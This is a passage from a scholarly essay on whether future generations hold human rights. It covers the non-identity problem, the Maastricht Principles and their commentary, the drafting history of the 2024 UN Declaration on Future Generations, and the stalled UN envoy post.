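It is also hard to decide where to set the minimum. Suppose a couple in a poor country have a child whose life will score 40. The child is loved and glad to be alive, but if the minimum is 50, the parents have harmed the child by having it. Lowering the minimum to 20 avoids this, but then Depletion no longer harms Ines. Even so, the threshold account is probably the best defence of individual rights for future people, because it gives Ines a complaint of her own.

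### Rights held by generations

Brown Weiss avoids the problem by giving rights to future generations "as a class". When a generation is alive, its members acquire individual rights. In *Our Rights and Obligations to Future Generations for the Environment* (1990), she compares the class's rights to cultural rights, which belong to communities that last through time. A generation will be alive in 2200 under either policy, and it will score 80 under Conservation and 30 under Depletion. The generation therefore seems to be worse off under Depletion even if none of its members is.

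Future generations can hold rights as groups only if a generation is the sort of group that can hold a right. A group right belongs to the group itself rather than to its members separately, and philosophers disagree about which groups can hold one (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Group Rights*). Herstein (2009), in *The Identity and (Legal) Rights of Future Generations*, argues that generations and age groups have no moral significance as groups.

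The objection is strong. A people has a language and institutions that survive when its members change, but a generation is little more than everyone alive in a certain period. If all of those individuals were different, it is unclear why they would still be the same generation in a worse condition, so the non-identity problem returns for the group. Rights of peoples are less vulnerable to it. For example, the Māori exist today, and Depletion could leave them worse off in 2200, whoever their members are then.

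Group rights also leave Ines without a claim of her own until she is born, and even then it is uncertain whether she can complain about what the government did earlier. If only her generation held a right when the government acted, the government could argue, as the officials might about the valley, that benefits to the generation as a whole made up for the damage to her.

Skillington (2018), in *Changing Perspectives on Natural Resource Heritage, Human Rights, and Intergenerational Justice*, uses the interest theory to reach a similar collective result. No single future person's interest in clean air and water is enough to justify strict duties on everyone alive today, but the interests of all future people together are. This explains well why the duties should be demanding, but it's less clear how it gives each person a right if no one person's interest would justify the duty.

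### Duties without rights

The American philosopher Bryan Norton took the difficulties as a reason to stop talking about rights. According to Brown Weiss, he held that if only individuals can hold rights, it is better to recognise general obligations to protect environmental systems, because it is not yet settled who will belong to future generations. An objective duty to keep groundwater clean does not depend on who later drinks it, or on whether those people would otherwise have existed. Earl's argument concerns obligations to future generations, so it does not rule out an objective duty, which need not be owed to anyone.

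Partridge mainly worries that duties to future people will carry less weight if those people have no rights. People generally pay their debts before they give to charity, even if the creditor is Exxon and the charity helps the poorest people in the world, because the creditor has a right to the money. If conservation is only generosity toward future people, governments may put it off until they have met every claim by the living. Future people could regret this, but they would have no grounds for indignation. Skillington describes opponents of rights for the unborn who do treat the duty this way, accepting a moral responsibility to consider future people's interests but not letting it limit economic growth.

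Partridge's comparison is less convincing for law. A ban on destroying ancient monuments is binding, unlike a request for charity, and a legislature can make an objective duty as strict as it likes. The greater drawback of an objective duty is that a breach wrongs nobody personally. A court could order the state to clean up the valley's groundwater, but the people who had fallen ill could not rely on the duty alone to demand compensation for a violation of their rights.

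Defenders of objective duties must also explain where those duties come from. One possibility is that governments should choose whichever policy has the better results, regardless of who enjoys them. This explains why Conservation, at 80, is better than Depletion, at 30. However, if more well-being is always better, governments may also have a reason to increase the population just because the additional people would be happy. Parfit explored the paradoxes that follow from this at length. A narrower duty to protect water supplies for whoever is there avoids this difficulty but needs its own justification.

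### The Maastricht Commentary's answer

In their commentary on Principle 1, Basson and colleagues cite Parfit's discussion of the non-identity problem, but they use it to support the different point that nobody can identify the specific individuals who will live in the future. They answer this point with the example of people in Mumbai in 2180, a class identified by place and date.

This answers the objection about identification well, and it closely resembles Feinberg's 1974 answer. The law often gives rights to people by description. A rule that every tenant must have a month's notice protects next year's tenants, even though the legislature doesn't know their names. Herstein similarly describes the leading philosophical defence of future people's rights as the view that a general rule gives rights to whichever actual individuals turn out to fit its description.

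But Parfit's problem would remain even if officials knew who every future person would be. Suppose they had complete lists of the residents of Mumbai in 2180, one under Depletion and one under Conservation. No one would appear on both. Everyone on the Depletion list would owe their existence to that policy, so none of them could say it had made them worse off. Basson and colleagues could say that the residents as a class are worse off, but that would rely on a group right, and Principle 1 is meant to protect individuals as well.

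Basson and colleagues write of denying these residents their "fundamental rights", which suggests a better answer. If these rights set a minimum that everyone must have, a policy can violate them without making anyone worse off than they would have been. This is essentially Caney's position, and it would protect the people of the valley, because drinking radioactive water puts them below any plausible minimum. Basson and colleagues do not develop this argument in their comment on the definition. If they did, they would also have to accept that a policy does not violate later generations' rights if it leaves them much poorer but still above the minimum.

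## The Maastricht Principles and their case that the rights already exist

Even if people born later can hold rights against the living, international law may not give them any. The Maastricht Principles of 2023 are the fullest attempt to show that it already gives them rights. Principle 2 states, in the present tense, that future generations "are legally entitled to human rights".

### Who wrote the Principles, and what authority they have

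Seven people drafted the *Maastricht Principles on The Human Rights of Future Generations*. Their chair was Sandra Liebenberg, a South African law professor and former vice-chair of the UN committee on economic, social and cultural rights. The others included two former UN special rapporteurs (independent experts who report to the UN on a particular subject), a Cree lawyer who advises First Nations in Canada, and senior staff of Oxfam America and the Center for International Environmental Law. Suárez Franco and Liebenberg date the start of the project to 2017 in *The Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations*. The drafters consulted scholars, campaign groups and members of Indigenous Peoples over nearly six years, and a meeting of experts in Maastricht adopted the text on 3 February 2023.

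Fifty-eight people endorsed the Maastricht Principles, including Navi Pillay, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, and two sitting members of the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights. All signed in a personal capacity, so their signatures do not commit the committee or any other institution. The 58 include all seven drafters and five of the six members of the project's steering group, which leaves 46 endorsers from outside those groups.

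Ararteko's *Future Generations as Subjects of Human Rights*, a page by the Basque ombudsman, classes the Principles as soft law. That label is generous, because soft law usually comes from states or their organisations. *Future Generations Litigation and Transformative Changes in Environmental Governance* describes them more exactly as "non-binding but expert-drawn". Article 38(1) of the International Court of Justice's Statute treats the work of leading jurists only as a "subsidiary means" of determining what the law is, so a judge can use the Principles as a guide but has to find the rule itself elsewhere.

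Expert texts can still be influential. The Principles follow three earlier sets from Maastricht, adopted in 1986, 1997 and 2011, on economic and social rights and on states' duties beyond their borders. According to Maastricht University, judges and UN bodies have used its expert opinions.

The drafters aim to both clarify and develop the law, but they use "must" for both existing and new duties. OpenGlobalRights calls the recognition of future generations as rights-holders the Principles' most important contribution, and contrasts it with recent UN texts that refer only to "interests". Calling it a contribution implies that states had not already accepted it.

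Basson and colleagues published their commentary of about 250 pages in *Human Rights Quarterly* in 2025. It gives sources for each principle, up to 30 September 2024. Its central claim is more cautious than Principle 2, because it describes the human rights of future generations as "emerging as a general principle of law", and a principle that is still emerging does not yet entitle anyone to anything. Basson and colleagues also want courts to clarify rights and obligations that "have so far remained uncertain".

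### The legal argument

Principle 2 gives three legal bases for the rights of future generations. As an argument, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Human rights law protects all people, and no human rights treaty limits that protection to people now alive.
2. In many other instruments, states have recognised duties toward future generations.
3. Legal systems and belief traditions all over the world recognise similar duties.
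4. Therefore, future generations already have human rights under international law.

Human rights treaties set no time limit on the rights they protect, as the Maastricht Principles state, but it is less clear what follows from this. Suppose that a city by-law with no expiry date entitles every resident to borrow books from the public library. If the by-law is still in force in 2100, a girl born in 2090 will be able to borrow books, but it does not follow that the council wrongs her if it closes the library in 2040. Similarly, the lack of a time limit in human rights treaties shows that people born in 2090 will have human rights once they are alive, provided the treaties last, but not that states owe them anything before then.

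Someone who buries a bomb at a school today can violate the rights of children born later, which suggests a way to close this gap. But this is a moral argument, and to make it a legal one, a lawyer has to show that a treaty obligation can bind a state before the person it protects exists.

The wording of some human rights instruments makes this case harder to argue. Under Article 1 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, all human beings "are born free and equal", which suggests that rights begin at birth. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires each state to secure the rights of individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction", and someone who will be born in 2090 is not yet in any territory.

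Principle 14 deals with jurisdiction by extending a state's obligations to any situation in which its conduct foreseeably affects people's human rights. This rule is copied from the 2011 Maastricht Principles, which were also written by experts. It has some independent support. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, for example, has accepted that a state can have obligations to children abroad who are harmed by its greenhouse gas emissions. But those children were alive, and extending jurisdiction to people in another century goes further.

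### How the Commentary interprets the treaties

Basson and colleagues rely partly on the treaties' silence, but they also argue that the Vienna Convention's rules of interpretation, taken together, allow judges to read the rights of future generations into existing treaties.

The Maastricht Principles' best argument is from the purpose of the treaties. Human rights courts insist that rights must be practical and effective, and a right to water would be worth little to people born in 2090 if states could lawfully poison every river before then. This is a good reason to interpret the treaties as forbidding states to make future compliance impossible. However, an objective duty to keep the treaties workable would serve the same purpose without requiring the unborn to hold rights in the meantime.

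Judges may also look at how a treaty came about. Basson and colleagues quote a statement from the drafting of the Universal Declaration that the planned treaty should "ensure that future generations would enjoy" the rights. The statement shows that the drafters wanted the rights to last, and it is consistent with each generation acquiring them at birth.

Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, judges must also consider the parties' later practice if it establishes that they agree on an interpretation. The most important example in the Commentary is a 2022 General Assembly resolution on the right to a healthy environment, in which states recognised that environmental damage threatens "the ability of present and future generations to enjoy human rights". Basson and colleagues treat this as explicit recognition of future generations' rights. The wording implies that future people will have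 human rights, but it leaves open whether they have any now.

The Commentary relies heavily on the committees that monitor human rights treaties. The Human Rights Committee, for instance, wrote in 2018 that climate change and other environmental harm threaten the ability of future generations to enjoy the right to life. But these committees consist of independent experts, and Article 31 concerns agreement among states. The International Law Commission, the UN body that works to codify international law, concluded in 2018 that a committee's pronouncement may prompt or reflect state practice, but that nobody should presume that a silent state agrees with it.

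Some of the evidence also comes from supporters of the Principles. Basson and colleagues cite reports by UN special rapporteurs as persuasive support for the rights of future generations. One of those reports is by Magdalena Sepúlveda Carmona, who helped to draft the Principles, and another is by Surya Deva, who endorsed them. Both reports may well be right, but they don't show that the view has spread beyond the Principles' drafters and endorsers.

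### From duties to rights

The second basis in Principle 2 is the large number of instruments outside human rights law that mention duties to future generations. Few of them expressly impose a binding duty. The World Heritage Convention of 1972 does, giving each party a "duty" to ensure the "transmission to future generations" of its cultural and natural heritage.

If a party lets an ancient temple collapse, it breaks the treaty, and the other parties can complain. The preamble describes the loss of heritage as impoverishing "all the nations of the world", which suggests that the duty exists at least partly for their sake. Under the interest theory, people born later would also have a right if their interest in seeing the temple were a sufficient reason for the duty. The word "transmission" can plausibly be read that way, but a lawyer would have to make the case treaty by treaty.

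Basson and colleagues claim only that the instruments on the environment and heritage, considered together, recognise "moral obligations" and responsibilities toward future generations. These can help a judge decide how much a state must do for a person who has a right, but they are a weak basis for adding a new class of rights-holders.

### Whether there is enough state practice

The drafters' third basis is national law and the world's religious and Indigenous traditions. A study that Basson and colleagues cite found that 41% of the world's constitutions explicitly protect future generations, though constitutional protection need not take the form of a right. Ordinary legislation varies too. A Rwandan environmental law of 2005 refers to equal rights for present and future generations. The Well-being of Future Generations Act in Wales created a commissioner to monitor public bodies, but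 Basson and colleagues acknowledge that it gives representatives of future generations no way to seek a remedy for violations of those generations' rights.

The religious and Indigenous sources cover much more of humanity. In one Islamic account, the Earth is a "joint usufruct", which each generation may use as long as it does not harm the interests of later generations. The Iroquois and other North American peoples traditionally consider the next seven generations when making decisions, and the Māori practise *kaitiakitanga*, the active guardianship of natural resources. Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh, one of the drafters, defended the use of Indigenous thought in interpreting international law in a 2023 reply to Stephen Humphreys.

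These traditions are good evidence that concern for later generations is not a Western invention. But most of them describe duties of the living rather than claims of the unborn. If they support a general principle of law, it is probably stewardship, which would be an objective duty.

Custom is harder still to establish, because constitutions that impose duties on the state do not show that states believe the unborn hold rights.

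The argument therefore supports a weaker claim than Principle 2. It gives good reason to think that human rights treaties will protect people once they are born, and that states have some duties to prepare for this. It is still unclear whether states already owe those duties to the unborn, and Basson and colleagues' word "emerging" describes the position better than "entitled".

### What the Principles would require of a new coal mine

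The Principles declare that the rights exist. They also divide a state's obligations into duties to respect, protect and fulfil, as other human rights texts do.

Suppose a government licenses a company to mine coal beside a river for 30 years. Power stations abroad will burn the coal. After the mine closes, acidic water carrying toxic metals will seep into the river for at least a century, and villagers downstream will drink from it.

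The duty to respect applies to the state's own conduct, including granting the licence. Under Principle 16, a state must refrain from conduct that it foresees, or ought to foresee, will create or contribute to a "substantial risk" of violating future generations' rights. According to Basson and colleagues, a substantial risk is real rather than theoretical. The harm must be significant but need not be serious.

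Basson and colleagues take the idea of expected harm from negligence law to explain how a state can be liable before any harm occurs. Officials multiply each reasonably possible harm by its probability and add up the results. If a mine has a 10% chance of poisoning the water of 5,000 people and a separate 50% chance of poisoning the water of 400 others, the expected number of people harmed is 500 plus 200, or 700. Principle 6(e) forbids officials to reduce that figure merely because the victims will live later.

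This standard is broader than the one the European Court of Human Rights has applied to the right to life, which is whether the authorities knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk to an identified individual or individuals. The villagers of 2090 would probably not meet that test because nobody can identify them, even though the risk to them could be foreseeable and substantial.

The river pollution clearly meets the standard in Principle 16, because officials can predict where the water will flow and who will drink it. The mine's effect on the climate is harder to assess. Principle 17(d) lists "contributing to" climate change as a violation. Read literally, that would cover the emissions from a school bus, so it makes more sense when combined with the requirement of a substantial risk. But under Principle 9, states should also consider harmful conduct "in aggregate", so the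 government could not defend the mine just by showing that its share of the world's emissions is tiny. The Principles set no numerical threshold for when a contribution becomes a violation.

The duty to protect would also require the state to regulate the company's mine, monitor the water and hold the company to account if it broke the rules. Principle 25 gives the company its own duties, including assessing and disclosing the risks to later generations.

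Principle 19(b) goes further and makes it a violation for states to fail to phase out fossil fuels "within the shortest possible time". The states with the greatest responsibility and capacity must move fastest, so a rich country would find it harder than a poor one to justify a new mine. Basson and colleagues cite a joint statement by five treaty committees, which called on states to "contribute effectively" to phasing out fossil fuels, and the 2024 Pact for the Future, in which states refer to "transitioning away" from them. Neither phrase requires states to act within the shortest possible time, so the drafters are developing the law here.

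The duty to fulfil requires the state to take positive steps. Before granting the licence, it would have to study the mine's effects on future generations as well as on people living nearby. If it refused the licence, it would still have to invest in a fair transition away from coal, which would presumably include help for the miners. Under Principle 21, failing to provide enough money for this is itself a violation.

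### The reversed burden of proof

Normally, anyone who says that a mine will cause harm has to prove it. This is difficult if the harm lies decades ahead and the mining company has most of the data. Principle 9(c) reverses the burden of proof "in all circumstances", so anyone who wants to start or continue an activity must show that it will not violate future generations' rights.

In the case of the mine, a representative of future villagers would first have to show reasonable grounds for concern, such as rivers polluted by similar mines. The company would then have to prove that its mine was safe. The larger and less reversible the possible harm, the stronger its proof would have to be. A company whose waste might make a river undrinkable for a century would need much better evidence than one whose lorries might damage a road.

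Basson and colleagues present this as the established meaning of the precautionary principle, the rule that scientific uncertainty does not excuse a state from preventing serious harm. They overstate the agreement. One of their main sources is the 1998 Wingspread Statement, which no government adopted. In a 2010 judgment on pulp mills beside the River Uruguay, the International Court of Justice accepted that precaution might be relevant to interpreting the treaty between Argentina and Uruguay, but declined to treat it as reversing the burden of proof.

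A rule that applies in all circumstances also applies to the alternatives to the mine. If the government plans a nuclear power station instead, its builders must prove that the waste will be safe for later generations. If it keeps its old coal plants running, their owners must prove the same thing, because Principle 9(c) covers people who "persist" in an activity. It might be that none of them could, and the government would then still have to compare the risks, because the burden of proof would not determine which to accept.

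Even if a general reversal of the burden of proof goes too far, it is sensible to shift the burden for a particular project, because a company that wants a licence can afford studies that future villagers cannot commission. If the company has not done those studies, the resulting uncertainty should count against it.

### Victims who are not yet born

Most human rights bodies accept complaints only from victims or their representatives. Principle 29 counts future generations as victims if they face a substantial and reasonably foreseeable risk of a violation. If a government licenses an activity that creates such a risk for people who will drink from a river in 2090, those people are victims from the day it grants the licence. Principle 30 requires states to let representatives go to court for future generations.

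Basson and colleagues compare future generations to the "potential victims" whom courts already recognise. In 1989, for instance, the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain would violate Jens Soering's rights if it extradited him to the United States, where he risked inhuman treatment on death row. The case shows that a state can violate rights by creating a risk of future harm. But Soering was already alive, so the case does not show that someone who does not yet exist can be a victim.

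In 1982, the Human Rights Committee considered a complaint about the dumping of toxic waste, which a woman from Port Hope, Ontario, had brought on behalf of "present and future generations". It rejected the complaint because she had not first used the remedies available in Canada, and wrote that it did not have to decide whether anyone could complain for future generations. Basson and colleagues correctly observe that the Committee did not rule out such complaints, but it did not accept them either. It treated her mention of future generations as an expression of concern that showed how important the matter was.

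The timing of the breach is also a difficulty. Principle 31 makes a state responsible from the moment it fails to meet its obligations. But under Article 14(3) of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs. The International Court of Justice applied this rule in Bosnia's case against Serbia, holding that a state is responsible for failing to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. If the same rule governed the mine, the state would not be responsible until the villagers' water was poisoned.

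Basson and colleagues acknowledge that Principle 31 may deviate from Article 14(3). They reply that human rights law is a special body of rules that displaces the general rules, and cite rulings that states violated the right to life even though the victim survived. A simpler answer may be enough for the mine. Article 14(3) covers duties to prevent an event, whereas Principle 16 forbids a state to create a substantial risk. A state breaches that duty when it creates the risk, just as drunk driving is illegal even if nobody is hurt. This answer works only if states already have such a duty toward people not yet born.

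### Reparation for the unborn

If a court found against the state, it would first have to order an end to the violation, which would probably mean stopping the mine. The Principles then provide for restitution, compensation and satisfaction, the same forms of reparation as in general international law. Restitution might mean cleaning the river. Satisfaction might include a public apology and a lasting record of what the state did, since villagers in 2090 may struggle to find out who was responsible.

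Compensation is harder to provide because nobody can pay a person who does not yet exist. Basson and colleagues propose that a trustee hold the money and either preserve its value or spend it on restoring what the victims have lost. They cite recent judgments that set up funds, including one in 2022 in which the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights ordered a development fund for the Ogiek, an Indigenous people in Kenya. Such a fund is a useful model because it can benefit members of the community born later as well as those alive now.

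A court would also have to decide how much to set aside for harm that may never happen. Basson and colleagues favour basing reparation partly on probability. In a simple version, if there were a 40% chance that the mine would cause illness costing €50 million, the state would pay €20 million into the fund. The fund would be too small if the illness occurred, and there would be no victims to compensate if it did not. A court could reduce this problem by reviewing the amount as evidence came in.

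The non-identity problem also complicates reparation. Basson and colleagues explain that reparation generally aims to put victims in the position they would have been in without the harm, but by 2090 most of the villagers may owe their existence to the mine. Principle 34 has a better test for these cases, which is that restitution should restore the victims' ability to enjoy their human rights "to the greatest possible extent". Like the threshold account of harm, this test does not require a court to imagine the victims' lives without the mine.

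A court could stop the mine and order a clean-up under an objective duty alone. Recognising future generations as rights-holders would make the clearest practical difference to the compensation fund, because it is meant to repay particular people for a wrong done to them.

### How courts and other bodies have used the Principles

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights cited the Principles in *Habitantes de La Oroya v. Peru* in November 2023, less than ten months after their adoption. The case concerned a town in the Andes where a metal smelter had polluted the air, soil and water. The Court held that Peru should have acted even without scientific certainty about the pollution's effect on each resident. Its orders included better air quality standards and specialised health care.

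The passage that cites the Principles begins with the rights of future generations but draws a conclusion about children. According to Basson and colleagues, it says those rights oblige states to guarantee the human rights "of girls and boys" and not to endanger their rights in the future. This is close to Principle 7, which protects today's children as they grow up. It is an example of the shift between living children and future generations that Nolan, who endorsed the Principles, criticises. The judgment shows that an international court found the Principles worth citing, but the court did not have to decide whether a person born in 2090 already has a right against Peru.

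Some public bodies have accepted more of the argument. Ararteko adopts the view that human rights have no time limit and apply in full to future generations. In the Council of Europe, Cegonho devoted part of a 2024 report to the Principles, describing them as an attempt to clarify the scope of future generations' human rights. The parliamentary committee behind the report unanimously approved a draft resolution inviting governments to protect the rights of future generations "both at the individual and the collective level". The draft does not mention the Principles, but this wording matches their position that future people hold rights both individually and as groups. It calls for "political will" from governments to protect those rights, but does not state that the law already requires them to do so.

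## The UN Declaration on Future Generations

On 22 September 2024, less than 20 months after the experts adopted the Maastricht Principles, governments adopted the Pact for the Future at the UN's Summit of the Future in New York. The Pact is a political agreement on peace, development and UN reform. In its second annex, the Declaration on Future Generations, governments promise to safeguard the "needs and interests" of future generations. The first draft also referred to future generations' rights, but the negotiators removed every such reference before the summit.

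### How states adopted it

Secretary-General António Guterres proposed the summit in *Our Common Agenda*, a 2021 report that also called for a UN envoy for future generations. In a March 2023 UN policy brief, *To Think and Act for Future Generations*, he wrote that people were better able than ever to foresee the long-term effects of their decisions, yet still made most of the important ones without regard for the long term. Jamaica and the Netherlands then led the negotiations on the Declaration.

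States adopted the Pact and its annexes by consensus, which at the UN means without a vote, not that every state agreed. Two weeks later, at the UN General Assembly's *18th plenary meeting* (2024), governments put their reservations on record. Argentina dissociated itself from the Pact and all its annexes. Russia distanced itself from parts of the Pact but supported the Declaration "in its entirety", as evidence that states could still reach consensus. The School of International Futures, which campaigns for the envoy, therefore overstates the agreement in *A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait* when it describes the Declaration as "unanimously supported by all UN member states".

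### What legal force it has

The Declaration is soft law, as several governments pointed out. At the same UN General Assembly meeting, the United Kingdom called it "not a legal document" and said that it could not impose obligations or liability on anyone. The United States understood the Pact and its annexes to leave all rights and obligations under international law unchanged. Iran considered these documents voluntary.

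These statements make the Declaration weak evidence of custom, though a judge could still cite it as background when interpreting a treaty.

The British delegate added that the Declaration could not affect the rule against applying the law of state responsibility retrospectively. He did not say which clause worried him, but it was most likely the fourth commitment, where states promise "effective measures to remedy past tragedies and their consequences", since former colonies could cite those words in claims for reparation. If so, at least one government was checking the text for words that might create liability.

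Guterres told the 2024 summit that governments were committing themselves "for the first time" to taking their descendants' interests into account. UNESCO's member states had made nearly the same promise in 1997, also using the phrase "needs and interests". The main difference was that heads of state and government made the 2024 promise.

### What the adopted text protects

The Declaration has a preamble, ten guiding principles, thirteen commitments and nine actions. The principles set out general aims, such as peace and gender equality. In the commitments, states "pledge" to pursue policies on subjects from migration to health, and the actions describe how governments and the UN will carry them out.

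In the Declaration, states refer to the "needs and interests" of future generations 11 times but never describe future generations as holding rights. The rights in the text belong to women and girls, to Indigenous Peoples, or to "all".

A promise to "safeguard" interests is stronger than a promise to consider them. Officials who honestly study the waste site and approve it anyway have considered the interests of the valley's future residents but have hardly safeguarded them. The same verb could create an objective duty in a treaty, but in the Declaration it creates a political commitment. Critics could therefore accuse the government of breaking a promise, but not of acting illegally.

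Principle 8 seems to come closest to giving future generations rights. It describes the full and equal participation of "persons with disabilities of present and future generations", including the opportunity to take part in decisions, as critical to leaving no one behind. Nobody can take part in a decision made before she was born, so the clause must mean that disabled people born later should be able to participate once they are alive. Decisions made today can still prevent that, since a government that builds a parliament without ramps will shut out wheelchair users born in 2060. But the clause doesn't describe participation as a right that disabled people not yet born already have.

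In the thirteenth commitment, states promise to protect "the right to the enjoyment of the highest attainable standard" of health, so as to promote well-being "for present and future generations". They describe future generations as beneficiaries of the policy, but not as holders of the right.

Principle 2 calls for respect for human rights "for all" and "without distinction or discrimination of any kind". Like the silence of the human rights treaties, this wording shows at most that people born later will have rights once they are alive. A supporter of the Maastricht Principles could argue that "all" includes the unborn and that a person's date of birth is a forbidden distinction. But it's hard to see why states would have included future generations here without naming them, when they named them in so many other clauses.

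### How the drafts lost their references to rights

The negotiations produced the United Nations' *Zero Draft of the Declaration on Future Generations* and then three revisions: *REV1 Declaration on Future Generations*, *REV2 Declaration on Future Generations* and *REV3 Declaration on Future Generations*. Three clauses show most of what changed.

| Version | What states reaffirm | Prosperity | Health |
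|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft | "obligations to future generations" | "rights of future generations to thrive" | "rights of future generations" to health |
| Revision 1 | "obligations to future generations" in the Rio Declaration | "ability of future generations to thrive" | future generations "will enjoy the same right" |
| Revision 2 | "pledge to future generations" in the Rio Declaration | "opportunity for future generations to thrive" | "right of future generations" to health |
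| Revision 3 and adopted text | "pledge to future generations" in the Rio Declaration, among other texts | "opportunity for future generations to thrive" | a right to health, with no holder named |

The change from "obligations" to "pledge" matters as much as the loss of the word "rights". An obligation to future generations is owed to them, so revision 1 still implied that they had rights, even in a sentence that did not use the word. The adopted preamble reaffirms states' "respective obligations under international law", but does not say that states owe these obligations to future generations.

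In fairness to the negotiators, "pledge" describes the Rio Declaration more accurately, since that text is soft law too.

The negotiators made a similar change to how the declaration describes responsibility. In the zero draft, present generations "carry a responsibility towards future generations", whereas in the adopted text they are to "act with responsibility towards safeguarding" future generations' needs and interests. The responsibility is now for safeguarding those needs and interests, and the text no longer says that present generations owe it to anyone.

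References to rights disappeared unevenly. On health, revision 1 had the most careful wording, because the future tense in "will enjoy the same right" fits the ordinary view that people acquire human rights at birth. Revision 2 went back to a "right of future generations", which was the last such reference to be removed.

Another deletion could matter to litigants. The zero draft acknowledged that the challenges facing the world are "more foreseeable than in the past", but the first revision omitted this sentence. A state's responsibility for a risk often depends on whether it ought to have foreseen the harm, so a lawyer could have quoted the sentence against any government that claimed ignorance.

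Some of the changes also weakened promises to living people. Revision 2 required that human rights be "respected and fulfilled", whereas the adopted text requires states to respect, protect and promote them. The zero draft's promise to "guarantee climate justice" became a note that the concept is important "for some". Negotiators may therefore have dropped references to the rights of future generations partly because some governments wanted less human rights language of any kind.

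This history counts against the Maastricht Principles' claim that future generations are already "legally entitled" to human rights, because governments considered the word "rights" and chose another. But they did not deny that future generations have rights. Negotiators often drop a word just to avoid an argument about it, as UNESCO's members may have done in the 1990s.

### Which states wanted changes

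The published drafts show what changed from one version to the next, but not which governments objected to "rights" or "obligations". This is partly because of how the drafts were written. At the October UN General Assembly meeting, Pakistan complained on behalf of 16 states, including China, Egypt, Iran and Russia, that the diplomats leading the talks had prepared successive drafts themselves instead of letting states negotiate line by line.

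At the meeting, Egypt regretted that the Declaration no longer mentioned nuclear disarmament. Revision 3 had included the aim of "a safer world without nuclear weapons". The omission is striking because the International Court of Justice made its best-known remarks about future generations in an opinion on those weapons. South Africa blamed nuclear-armed states for the weak language on disarmament in the Pact, but did not say who had removed the reference from the Declaration.

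Hungary rejected the paragraph on migration. Austria said the paragraph conflicted with its national policy but accepted it for the sake of consensus. Canada and Australia regretted that the text left out sexual and reproductive health and rights. Iran recorded a reservation about the term "reproductive rights".

No government at the meeting complained that the Declaration no longer referred to the rights of future generations. Even the United Kingdom, which wanted stronger language on human rights, did not mention the rights of future generations. Canada came closest to recognising such rights when it said it understood the Pact's references to reproductive rights to "apply to all women and girls, including future generations". Canada did not elaborate, but it probably meant that women born later will have these rights when they are alive.

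The criticism came from outside the negotiations. Surya Deva, the UN special rapporteur on the right to development and an endorser of the Maastricht Principles, called the draft "problematic because it does not use the language of rights". Eco-Business' *The United Nations wants to appoint a special envoy for future generations* quotes him, but also wrongly says that member states acknowledged the need to consider future generations' rights.

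### The Special Envoy

States also became more cautious about the proposed envoy. In the zero draft, they "encourage" the Secretary-General to appoint one, and in revision 2 they "request" it. In the adopted text, they only "take note" of the proposal, a phrase that in UN usage expresses neither approval nor disapproval.

Guterres went ahead anyway. World Federalist Movement-Institute for Global Policy's *One Big Step Closer to a UN Special Envoy on Future Generations* reports that Guy Ryder, the UN's Under-Secretary-General for Policy, announced at a conference in Hamburg on 7 October 2024 that there would be an envoy. Ryder expected the appointment "in the coming weeks", according to Tilbury's *Future Generations in Global Governance* (2026). By March 2025 Guterres was promising it for later that year (Global Issues, *Pact for the Future*, 2025).

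By then the UN was running out of cash. In the United Nations' *Proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025), Guterres reported that member states owed $760 million in unpaid contributions at the end of 2024 and that the UN started 2025 with a cash deficit of $135 million. His proposed budget of $3.7 billion still included money for the envoy's office. The budgetary committee refused to create the post in June 2025, according to Adam Day's *How a Special Envoy for Future Generations Could Help Rescue UN80* (United Nations University).

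Guterres then cut the whole budget proposal to about $3.24 billion, which is 15.1% below the 2025 budget, according to IISD, a Canadian research institute. The new version left out the envoy. States approved $3.45 billion, according to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*.

Officials had finished the envoy's terms of reference by July 2025. But *Paragraph 32(a)*, the web page where the UN tracks the promised appointment, lists it as "temporarily on hold" because of the UN's finances and its reform programme, UN80. Tilbury, a former Commissioner for Future Generations in Gibraltar, found no change by August 2026. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so the next Secretary-General will probably make the decision.

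Money explains some of the opposition to the post, but probably not all of it. The committee rejected the post before Guterres proposed the deepest cuts, and states had already declined to endorse the envoy in 2024, when they settled on the wording "take note". Day argues that the post would be worth its small cost because the envoy could help states decide which of the UN's many tasks to keep, and could speak for people with little influence over the cuts. He concedes that member states have been sceptical of the post.

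### Other follow-up and the 2028 review

The UN has made more progress with less visible measures. The Secretary-General's office is setting up a network of staff across UN bodies to promote long-term thinking. The network was due by 30 June 2026, though the United Nations' tracking page, *Paragraph 31*, lists it as "in progress". Tilbury also describes a Group of Friends of Future Generations, through which Jamaica and the Netherlands press other governments to act on the Declaration.

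Political support is less certain than it looked in October 2024. According to a programme committee's report for the United Nations (2025), Russia, which had backed the whole Declaration, dissociated itself from references to implementing the Pact and its annexes in the work of the board that coordinates UN agencies.

The European Union has moved faster. On 4 March 2026 the European Commission adopted a Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness, which it presents as a contribution to the Pact. According to Tilbury, the strategy covers education, jobs, housing and inherited wealth, and strengthens a "Youth Check" of how major proposals will affect young people. Most of this concerns people already alive, so a Youth Check would miss the danger at the waste site, just as an assessment of children's best interests would.

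States will review the Declaration at a high-level meeting during the General Assembly's 83rd session, which opens in September 2028, and the Secretary-General must report to them on how they have carried it out. The zero draft had offered stronger options, including an annual forum and an annual report, but the adopted text provides for only one meeting and one report. The Declaration sets no numerical targets, so the report will have to rely largely on what governments choose to count as progress.

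## What international courts have said in climate cases

In March 2023, the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what states must do about climate change. Both of its questions mentioned future generations, though the Declaration that governments adopted eighteen months later leaves out those generations' rights. By the time the Court answered in July 2025, two regional human rights courts and a UN committee had also dealt with climate cases. Their members all took future generations into account but disagreed over whether a state owes them anything.

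### The questions put to the International Court of Justice

In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice mentioned "generations unborn" as a reason for protecting the environment. The obligation it then stated concerned the environment of other states and of areas outside national control, and did not mention future generations.

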